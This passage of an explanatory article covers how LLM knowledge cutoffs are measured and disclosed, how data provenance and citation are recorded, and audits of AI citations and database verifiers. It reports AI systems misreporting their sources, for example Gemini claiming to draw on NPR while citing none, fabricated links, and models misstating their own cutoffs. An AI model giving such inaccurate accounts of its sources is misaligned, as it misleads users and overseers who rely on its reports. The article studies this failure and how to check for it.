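Physicists used to calculate the largest part of this contribution from measurements of colliding electrons and positrons. Results from a newer experiment, CMD-3, then differed so much from earlier ones that, according to Hertzog and Hoferichter, no meaningful increase in the uncertainties could cover the difference. In 2025 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, which compiles the prediction, replaced the collision data with lattice calculations, in which computers simulate quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The group's paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the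 muon in the Standard Model* (2025), treats resolving the conflict in the collision data as a key part of future work.

Someone who relied on the 2022 release today would wrongly report a 4.2-sigma conflict between experiment and the Standard Model. They could still use the recommended value of the anomaly, because CODATA had left the Standard Model prediction out of it. The value's uncertainty, however, is now almost three times larger than it needs to be. Mohr and colleagues had warned of open questions about the hadronic part of the prediction.

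The Standard Model also hasn't passed a precise test, because the prediction is about four times as uncertain as the measurement. If the two were equally precise, with the prediction improved to match the measurement, the combined uncertainty would fall from about 63 to 21, which could reveal a conflict too small to detect now.

CODATA averaged two conflicting calculations of a coefficient in the theory of the electron's magnetism. The same coefficient appears in the muon's theory, and Hertzog and Hoferichter report in their review that better numerical sampling has lowered its value by about 0.8. The two calculations differed by 0.87, so the lower one now looks right and the average slightly too high.

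### How *Dated Data* finds an effective cutoff

A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data. Its effective cutoff is the date its knowledge of a given subject actually extends to. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced this distinction and a way to measure the effective cutoff. The models tested are old now, but their training data were open to inspection, so the researchers could check why the two dates differed.

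The method depends on a quantity called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose the text has n tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i. The perplexity is

exp[−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ].

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity, and Cheng and colleagues used this to date what a model had learned:

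1. They took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the monthly averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.
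5. They took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around March 2020, when the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. RedPajama was trained on data that included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. A user who trusted the date of the copy would have placed the effective cutoff almost four years too late.

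To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for passages resembling Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was from before 2023. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A 2023 crawl contains a lot of older text because other websites copy Wikipedia articles and don't update the copies. Falcon's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but copies of its articles on other sites still got in.

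Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Successive versions of one article also differ enough for the software to miss them. The training data may therefore contain one copy of the current version and many older ones.

The Pile avoided this problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the Pythia model trained without the repeats, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes extra copies of the newest version. Their method for estimating cutoffs gave much the same dates for large and small models and needed only about 100 articles.

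A low perplexity shows that a model predicts the wording of a text well, but not that it answers questions correctly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the perplexity measurements to five more models. The study also tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly, with three phrasings of each question. The models' cutoff was around 2023, but their answers did not clearly match any one year. The perplexity method also requires token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

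### Dating a model by asking questions

Anyone who can send questions to a model can instead look for the date after which its answers get worse. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, did this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They chose the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates and rejected any that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as one about the date of a public holiday. They accepted, for example, a question about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

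Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model then scored the answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. A statistical program ordered the scores by event date and searched for sudden drops in the average. It could find several drops for one model without an advance estimate of their number.

The table gives five of their results. The third column shows what each model answered when they asked it for its own cutoff.

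| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

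Several developers' dates were quite accurate as the point where knowledge ends, but a model's knowledge could decline over a long period before that date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the drop came ten months before the developer's date. It still answered about two thirds of the questions on later events, but averaged only 0.19 on them. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B placed its own almost three years before its developer's date.

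Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops mark different stages of training. That explanation may not hold for February 2023, when at least 13 of the 35 models had a drop, because the nine developers of those models are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the news sites may have become harder to crawl. Refusals also complicate the results, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events that its weights do cover.

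*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that controls better for changes in the questions from month to month. Its 9,000 multiple-choice questions cover financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. Each month has 200 questions, with the same mix of subjects and sources and equal numbers in Chinese and English. Financial researchers need to know a model's knowledge cutoff because they test trading methods on past data, and a model trained on later prices would appear to predict them.

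After checking statistically that accuracy does fall, Li and colleagues fit a curve with a high level H, a steady decline and a low level L. The predicted accuracy in month t is

- H, up to month s
- H − (H − L)(t − s)/(b − s), between months s and b
- L, from month b onwards.

The decline starts in month s, and they call month b the boundary. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and label the boundary imprecise if the middle 90 percent of the resulting dates spans more than six months. The precision varied between models. The dates can matter in practice, because some models did significantly worse after them at recalling company earnings and at ranking US assets by return.

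Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025 and its training data as extending to July 2025. A user who knew only the July date would expect five more months of reliable knowledge than Anthropic describes.

A single cutoff date also doesn't show gaps in older knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether models knew the names of challenges in Hackergame, a hacking contest that a Chinese university has held every year since 2014. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, gave the same invented list each time, even though its reported cutoff was October 2023 and years of contests had taken place before then. The names entered leading models within a window of about nine months, which the paper attributes to some change in how developers prepared their training data.

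A model can mislead people when it treats anything it doesn't remember as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell if academic references were real. All the models in the original group flagged far more genuine papers as fake from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023. Two Anthropic models with later cutoffs, added afterwards, did not show this rise. A user who knew a model's effective cutoff would know which of these warnings to distrust.

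### What developers disclose

Developers differ widely in how they report cutoffs. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested models from eight providers, four of which reported no cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026) lists dates for six models from the developers' documentation, including January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper calls these "knowledge or training-data cutoffs", so they may not all mean the same thing. *Re-Search* gives June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, a month earlier than the date Pęzik and colleagues attribute to the developer.

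The Chinese developers in the list are less specific. Alibaba reports no date for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and an outside audit estimated an effective cutoff of December 2024. DeepSeek's public summary of its training content gives a date for only some of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash data, which it places no later than about May 2025. The same audit estimated that model's effective cutoff as July 2025. A reported date can therefore be too early as well as too late, at least when it covers only part of the data.

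The EU and California now require AI developers to disclose some dates for their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary asks for the latest month in which the developer obtained data and the period over which it crawled the web. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose when they collected their data, whether they are still collecting it, and when they first used it.

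These rules mainly concern when a developer collected the data, but *Dated Data* found that text can be years older than its collection date. RedPajama's developers could have truthfully answered "2023", although the model best predicted the 2019 version of Wikipedia. Neither disclosure would give much help to a lawyer who wants to know whether a model has learned last year's tax changes.

### A cutoff statement modelled on a closing date

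A developer could publish a more useful statement by adapting what CODATA provides with each release.

| CODATA's practice | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| One closing date for all inputs | The last date of data collection, plus measured cutoffs for each major subject and language |
| A rule for inclusion: available at least as a preprint | The kinds of sources used, how the developer treated old versions and copies, and whether it repeated the newest versions |
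| A list of important later results | Major changes since the cutoff, with dates and links, updated after release |

For each subject, the statement should give the month when accuracy begins to fall and the month when it reaches its lowest level. A hypothetical entry would read, "US tax law, in English: accuracy declines from March 2025 and reaches its lowest level in August 2025." Someone preparing a return under rules from May 2025 would then know to look them up. The developer should also give the model these dates with each question, since models often misstate their own cutoffs.

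The list of later changes is the hardest part for AI developers to copy. Mohr and colleagues needed to name only a few results, because their field is small and they knew its literature. No developer could list everything that has changed in the world since a model's cutoff, but one could manage a list for a single subject, such as tax law or drug safety, particularly where an official register already records the changes.

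Testing a model on a single subject takes very little computing compared with training it. The first stage of *FinCutBench* covers 13 months for most models, with 200 questions a month and three attempts at each, for a total of 7,800 short answers. Writing good questions takes more effort, as the hand selection for *LLMLagBench* shows, and the work grows with every subject and language. Developers could share one set of questions, but they would have to keep adding new months and make sure that nobody trained a model on the questions to make it look more current.

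Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to publishing the inclusion rule. Cheng and colleagues note that many companies withhold their training data for competitive reasons. A detailed list of sources would reveal part of that data, but a developer could still explain how it handles old versions without naming its sources. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the measured cutoffs, because outsiders can already estimate them by asking the model questions. Outside measurement would be useful even if developers published their own figures, since a company could choose questions that make its model look up to date.

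Even a complete statement would not give a model the equivalent of a closing date. CODATA's evaluators can vouch for having considered each relevant result individually before settling on 133 inputs, but nobody reads the trillions of tokens in a training set. A measured cutoff is an average over many questions. Any single fact from before it may be missing from the weights or outnumbered by older versions, so a user who needs a particular fact to be current still has to look it up.

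## Tracing each value or claim to its source

Looking up a fact is much more useful if the answer shows where the fact came from. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) explains that PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for such records, describes entities, activities and agents. For CODATA's fine-structure constant, the published value is an entity, the calculation that produced it is an activity, and the task group is an agent.

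A citation is only a small part of the record of where a claim came from. To judge a citation, a reader needs to know whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim originated there. A link may open a real page that doesn't contain the claim, or one that repeats it from another source.

### A citation that looks sound

The 2009 *X-ray Data Booklet*, a pocket reference from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cites CODATA's 1998 constants, but its numbers match the 2006 release, as Hell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frequently Used References For Atomic Data In X-ray Spectroscopy*. For example, the booklet gives the Planck constant as 6.626 068 96(33) × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, while the 1998 value was 6.626 068 76(52). Checking only that the 1998 release exists would not reveal the mismatch.

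The booklet also omits a digit from the elementary charge, printing 1.602 176 87(40) × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs instead of 1.602 176 487(40). The missing 4 shifts the value by 9.6 times its real standard uncertainty, but it also makes that uncertainty look ten times larger by moving the parentheses one decimal place to the left. A reader who compared the misprint with the correct value would therefore think they agreed to within one standard uncertainty. A different check reveals the error, because the booklet also prints a product of constants that doesn't match the one calculated from its separate entries.

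Such slips are easy to make. Hell and colleagues' table of these changes repeats the 2014 Planck constant in its rows for 2018 and 2022, although the conversion factor beside it is correct. They advise anyone using old X-ray data to find out which units the original work used and which constants went into any later conversion.

### How databases label their values

The Particle Data Group shows in its Listings how the editors obtained each value of their own:

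- OUR AVERAGE is a weighted average of selected measurements.
- OUR FIT comes from fitting several related quantities to selected data at once.
- OUR EVALUATION is worked out from measurements of related quantities, because nobody measured this one directly.
- OUR ESTIMATE reflects the observed range of the data, without a formal statistical procedure.
- OUR LIMIT is a bound that the editors derived from measured ratios or other data.

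The labels affect how much a reader can infer from a number. For instance, a range marked OUR ESTIMATE has no exact statistical meaning, so readers shouldn't treat it as a standard uncertainty. The labels are easy to lose when people copy the values. The group prefers authors to cite the Review as a whole. That citation identifies the edition, but a reader has to go back to the Listings to find out whether a value was an average or an estimate.

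UniProt, a public database of proteins, labels both entries and individual statements. Expert curators review the entries in one section, Swiss-Prot, and software annotates those in the much larger section, TrEMBL. An evidence code on a statement shows whether it rests on a published experiment, a curator's inference, similarity to another protein or an automatic rule. The code usually comes with a reference to the relevant paper, protein or rule. If a curator has assumed that a mouse protein works like its human counterpart, the reference can identify the human entry. Any mistake in the human entry would carry over to the mouse entry, but a reader could see where to look for it.

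Nuclear physicists want to improve their records in similar ways. The main tables of recommended nuclear charge radii date from 2004 and 2013. Angeli, Balabanski and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards better nuclear charge radii* that both contain details or small corrections that are hard to understand from the published material. The evaluators behind the 2004 tables sometimes used a neighbouring element's correction factor without allowing for this in the uncertainty.

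Angeli and colleagues propose a new compilation that would keep the original data beside any reanalysis, so readers could trace what changed. Compilers would consult primary sources instead of relying on reviews. Radii from machine learning or partly empirical models would have distinct formatting, so readers don't mistake them for measurements. Compilers would add new papers promptly but let them affect the recommended values only after critical evaluation.

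Provenance also prevents people from using the same data twice. Physicists can use isotopes with known radii to calibrate how a spectral line responds to nuclear size, then use the calibrated line to obtain improved radii for the same isotopes. Angeli and colleagues warn against using the improved radii in another calibration without extreme care. Readers could easily make this mistake if a table listed these radii without their history, because they would look like independent measurements.

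### Citing data that changes

A web address and a title don't identify what a reader saw if the contents have since changed. The Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, addressed this in the Working Group on Data Citation's *Data Citation of Evolving Data*, which came out in 2015. Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, a draft revision, set out how a database can make its changing contents citable:

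1. The database keeps its earlier states and records when each change became visible.
2. When a user wants to cite some data, the database stores the query that selected them and the time it ran.
3. The query receives a permanent identifier. If the same query later returns different data, it receives a new one.
4. The database sorts the results consistently and stores a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the results has changed.
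5. A reader who follows the identifier can rerun the query on the data as they were, and preferably also on the current data.

If the database of Pennsylvania governors described earlier worked this way, the query for the current governor that returned Tom Wolf on 25 January 2023 would return Josh Shapiro on 2 February and receive a different identifier. Both citations would remain reproducible, even though the January answer was wrong.

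Rauber and Parsons recommend against identifying data by labels such as "major" and "minor" release, because the importance of a change depends on how the data is used. For example, correcting one typing error may make a published calculation impossible to reproduce.

A retrieval-grounded model can't follow these recommendations completely. Under them, databases should allow only queries that different systems can recompute exactly and should avoid, for example, similarity scores, which most retrieval systems use to choose documents. Many of the pages a model retrieves also belong to other people, who keep no public record of earlier versions. The developer would do better to store the passage the model received, with its address, access time and a checksum. Rauber and Parsons reject stored copies as a substitute for versioning, but their advice is for database owners, and someone citing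 another person's web page often has no alternative.

### Whether the cited page exists

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to 100 research queries. They requested each page and looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They concluded that a page had once existed if the archive had a copy, and classed the link as fabricated if it didn't.

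Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of links failed, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent appeared to be fabricated. Some of these apparent fabrications may have been genuine, since the archive doesn't contain every page. The research agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate even though it gave an average of 113 links per query, so a long list of references was no sign of reliability. OpenAI's research agent did much better, with 3.5 percent of links apparently fabricated, and most of its failed links were to pages that had once existed.

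Fabricated links are now fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but often proposed the same bad links again.

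### Whether it supports the claim

The largest recent audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages.

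| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not addressed by the cited pages | 7.0% |

By this count, the cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The crawler skipped social media and video sites, so some claims in the last row may have had support it could not read. If all of those claims were supported, the share without support would fall from 11.0 to 4.1 percent.

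The test was lenient in other ways. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. A cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. Xu and colleagues counted the claim as supported, though in less specific terms. A reader who wanted the 2026 schedule would have good reason to be stricter.

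They also found that the cited sites scored higher for credibility, on average, than those in the ordinary results beside them, but a site's credibility had little to do with whether the summary's claims matched it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants a common set of news questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 responses from May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of them, such as a cited page that didn't contain the claim or no sources at all. Gemini's rate was 72 percent, while the others ranged from 15 to 24 percent.

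These figures count whole responses, so they can't be compared directly with the 11 percent for individual claims in AI Overviews. If each claim had an independent 11 percent chance of being unsupported, a response with ten claims would have a 69 percent chance of containing at least one. The journalists also judged for themselves which problems were significant.

The assistants may have improved since. The share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent between the BBC's own two rounds of testing. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 results. For a newer project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how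 openly they attributed claims to sources.

Citations to research papers are less reliable. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reported citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent across AI search engines and research agents. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. DeepSeek-V4 did best, with 41.2 percent of its citations fully supporting the claim. Wrong citations were about as common in otherwise well-grounded answers as in poor ones, so readers can't infer from a good answer that its references are right.

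Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A trending sports search often has a simple answer that many pages state, but an unsolved scientific question may have no paper that addresses it exactly. A model that has to give a reference is then likely to cite a paper that only partly fits.

### Where research agents lose track of sources

A research agent typically divides its work among several components. One summarises web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. Facts and citations can become separated at each step. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared what each component received with what it wrote. They counted four kinds of error:

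- The component wrote something that its input didn't support.
- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It used cited input but left out the citation.
- It included some of the necessary citations but not all.

The table gives the share of sampled sentences with an error for two leading open-source agents, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent. For the verbatim extracts, an error means that cutting the passage out of its page removed necessary context.

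| Component's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extracts from web pages | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Summaries of web pages | 62.0% | 0.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% |
| Chapters | – | 61.6% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% |

MS-Agent summarises one page at a time, while AI-Q summarises all the pages from a search together, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. The figures are approximate because they come from 20 research tasks, and the model that classified the errors chose the same category as human reviewers for 76 percent of a sample.

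Some errors in the notes never reach the reader. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't support, and the rest were faulty citations. A reader who found an unsupported sentence would not know whether the fact was invented or had only lost its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original extracts instead of the rewritten notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percent, and the reports did not get worse. The second change resembles the proposal to keep original nuclear data beside any reanalysis, because both let later steps go back to what the source contained.

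### Whether the source is the origin

Most audits stop once they find that a page supports a claim, even if the page copied it. In one case from the EBU and BBC study, a journalist tried to trace a claim about Elon Musk that Gemini had attributed to a Wikipedia page without giving a link. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Radio-Canada found that 58 percent of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave it were Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia can be accurate, but it is meant to summarise what others have published, so facts rarely originate there.

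Language models may have written some cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines on politics, health and the environment. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a detector was able to classify 19,154 pages and labelled about 16 percent of them AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. A generated page may be correct, but the model that wrote it didn't witness or measure anything, so the evidence must come from another source.

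The list of sources under an answer isn't a full record of what the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages an assistant visits from those it cites. A claim may therefore come from a page that the answer doesn't list. Even a link to the original source doesn't guarantee that the claim is reliable, since the source may be a retracted paper.

### Labels for a model's claims

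A model could label its claims much as the Particle Data Group labels its values.

| Label for the claim | Nearest equivalent in the Particle Listings | What the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Read from a source | A single measurement with its reference | The passage, its address and the time of access |
| Calculated | OUR AVERAGE, OUR FIT, OUR EVALUATION or OUR LIMIT | The inputs and the formula |
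| Estimated | OUR ESTIMATE | The reasoning and a plausible range |
| Recalled | None | The model's version and its effective cutoff for the subject |

The group has no label for values recalled from memory, because its editors work from papers. A language model draws on memory constantly, even when it has documents to read. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 answered almost half of the questions correctly without searching. When such a model gives a correct answer with a link, the fact may have come from the linked page, or it may have come from the model's memory and the model then found a matching page.

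The labels would help only if they were true, and a model can describe its sources fluently but wrongly. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists found incorrect or unverifiable statements about sources in 54 percent of Gemini's responses, and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. One Gemini response to the American broadcaster NPR claimed to be "drawing from NPR sources", then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. The broadcasters had begun each question by asking for their own material where possible, and the study suggests that Gemini may have repeated the wording of that request without acting on it.

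Models are better at checking such statements than at writing them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked about research questions the papers might already have addressed. The systems described a paper as a near match for the question in 38 cases, and independent checks rejected 26 of these claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Dropping the rejected claims would have raised the share that were correct from 32 to 64 percent. The sample is small, and five wrong claims would have remained.

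The software that runs the model could apply some of the labels more reliably than the model itself. It has a log of the pages it fetched, so it can refuse the label "read from a source" unless the quoted passage appears in one of them. It can reserve "calculated" for results from a calculator or program whose inputs it has stored. The model could still choose the wrong passage or formula, but a reader could examine both.

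No log can show whether a model recalled a value or estimated it, because both kinds of value come directly from the model's weights. If someone asks for the population of a small town, the model may reproduce a census figure or generate a plausible number, and the two can look the same. A cautious system would label both "from the model, no source".

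## Checking a model's claims against a curated database

A claim that a model recalls from its weights comes without a source, but software can still compare it with a database record of the same fact. A system that fetches records before the model answers has to work out from the question alone which ones the model will need. A system that checks the answer afterwards has to find each claim and match it to the right record. A database check can show that a well-cited claim is wrong, which a citation audit can't do because it tests only whether the cited page supports the claim.

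### A verifier for chemistry

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested a program that checks a model's answers about molecules and crystals. It uses PubChem, a public database of molecules, the Materials Project, which holds calculated properties of solids, and a NIST database of molecular properties. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
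2. The program searches the answer for a named substance with a value attached, such as a formula. It uses fixed text patterns for this, so no second language model is involved.
3. It checks the notation, for example whether a formula is well formed.
4. It compares the value with the database record. A formula has to match exactly. A formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, can differ by up to 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25 percent.
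5. If the claim passes, the program leaves it alone. If it fails, the program gives the model the reference value and has it write a new answer.

Suppose a model's formula for the antibiotic ampicillin is missing one hydrogen atom. The program finds the formula, compares it with PubChem's, and returns the correct one, C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S. Anyone can later trace the correction to the PubChem record.

Polat and colleagues asked four models 528 questions, three times each. The models made no formula errors on the best-known compounds but got 58 percent of formulas wrong for the most recent ones, including new drugs such as sotorasib. Overall, the verifier reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22 to 4 percent. These figures exclude answers in which the program found no formula, about a fifth of the total with or without the verifier.

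The program returned a reference value in 31.5 percent of the formula cases, so it needed 3.2 times fewer retrievals than a system that supplies a record with every question. This mainly reduces how much the model has to read, because the program still has to consult a database to check most claims.

### Finding errors is harder than repairing them

Most of the improvement came from two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the table, net corrections are the cases the verifier fixed minus those it broke.

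| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 made almost no formula errors. Claude Sonnet 5 made some, but the verifier removed few of them. Both models were weaker on the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes, where the same method raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88 to 99 percent and GPT-5.5's from 82 to 93 percent. Polat and colleagues call these two gains suggestive because they don't clearly pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Across all four models, accuracy on the rarest isotopes rose from 44 to 76 percent.

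A short formula accounts for how much a verifier of this kind can help:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × f × b.

- e₀ is the share of claims that are wrong before the check, and e₁ is the share that are wrong afterwards.
- r_d is the detection rate, the share of wrong claims that the program flags.
- r_p is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong claims that the model then corrects.
- f is the share of correct claims that the program flags by mistake.
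- b is the share of those mistaken flags that lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The first term counts errors that survive the check, and the second counts errors that the check creates. For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. If the second term is small enough to ignore,

e₁ = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.22 × 0.205 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percent, close to the 4 percent that Polat and colleagues observed. The formula is true by definition when all the rates come from the same claims, so the agreement doesn't confirm a theory. Its use is in comparing possible improvements. Perfect repair would lower the result only from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.7 percent.

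The models repaired 80 to 97 percent of the errors that the program flagged, whatever the subject, but detection rates ranged from 19 to 94 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got half of its formulas wrong, and almost none were corrected because it wrote the numbers as subscripts, which the program couldn't read. Qwen3-235B got 59 percent of its formation energies wrong, and the program caught none of the 57 errors it could have flagged.

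Polat and colleagues then added a second test for formation energies. They asked a model the same question eight times and flagged the value if the answers disagreed. Detection rose from 19 to about 94 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The test also flagged 94 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. Because it provided no reference value, the models often replaced one wrong number with another. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without a database didn't help either. On formation energies, this made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed 35 wrong ones.

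Correcting a fact does not always correct the answer that depends on it. In 52 further tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, the models were right 83 percent of the time without the verifier and 80 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the flagged statements had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy rose to 90 percent when the program also calculated the final quantity from the verified facts and compared it with the model's result. Nearly all of that gain came from Qwen3-235B.

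### When fetching first works better

Polat and colleagues also tested a system that looked up each substance by name and put the record in the prompt before the model answered. In the molecule test, PubChem had the right record for all 141 compounds. Only 0.2 percent of the formulas in the answers were wrong, and 4.8 percent of answers had no readable formula, so about 5 percent of all answers were wrong or missing, compared with 25 percent for the verifier. When a question names a compound that PubChem covers, fetching the record first is better if accuracy matters more than the number of retrievals.

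The lookup worked badly for crystals, returning a record for only 27 of 127 crystal structures and 23 of 101 formation energies. Some records were for the wrong form of the material. Titanium dioxide, for example, can crystallise in several arrangements, and a question about one of them, rutile, returned the structure of another, which the Materials Project lists as the most stable.

With a perfect lookup, fetching the record before the model answers would be better for formation energies too. When the researchers supplied the correct record and told the models to restate its value, only 1 percent of answers were wrong or missing, against 33 percent with the verifier. With the same record but no instruction, 25 percent were wrong or missing. Checking afterwards is still useful for claims that nobody could have predicted from the question, such as a formula that a model mentions halfway through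 a long explanation.

### When the claim and the record are both right

A value can differ from the one in the database and still be correct, because it holds under different conditions or follows different conventions. These conditions and conventions are the value's reference frame.

Polat and colleagues checked models' band gaps against values from the Materials Project. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can move through a solid and carry current, and it largely determines whether the material is an insulator or a semiconductor. The Materials Project's values were calculated with a standard method that puts the gap 1 to 2 electronvolts too low, while the models usually gave experimental values. A simple comparison flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental results. A verifier that acted on those flags would have replaced good measurements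 with less accurate calculations. When the researchers accepted either the calculated or the experimental value, the error rate fell from 34.6 percent to zero.

The choice between calculated and experimental values mattered little for formation energies. The calculated values apply at absolute zero and the experimental ones at room temperature, but on average they differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom, which is within the verifier's tolerance. Accepting either value removed only nine of the apparent errors.

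The Sackur–Tetrode constant, which physicists use to calculate the entropy of a gas, depends on a choice of standard pressure. CODATA lists about −1.1517 for 100 kilopascals, the modern convention, and about −1.1649 for 101.325 kilopascals, the older standard atmosphere. The verifier's reference used the older convention, so models that gave the modern value looked wrong.

This mistake lowered scores in a test on 35 of CODATA's 2022 constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly without the verifier. With it, their scores fell to 97 and 94 percent, because it flagged correct answers and the models then changed them. The drop disappeared when the researchers corrected the outdated reference. These models had an e₀ of zero in the formula above, so the check could only create errors.

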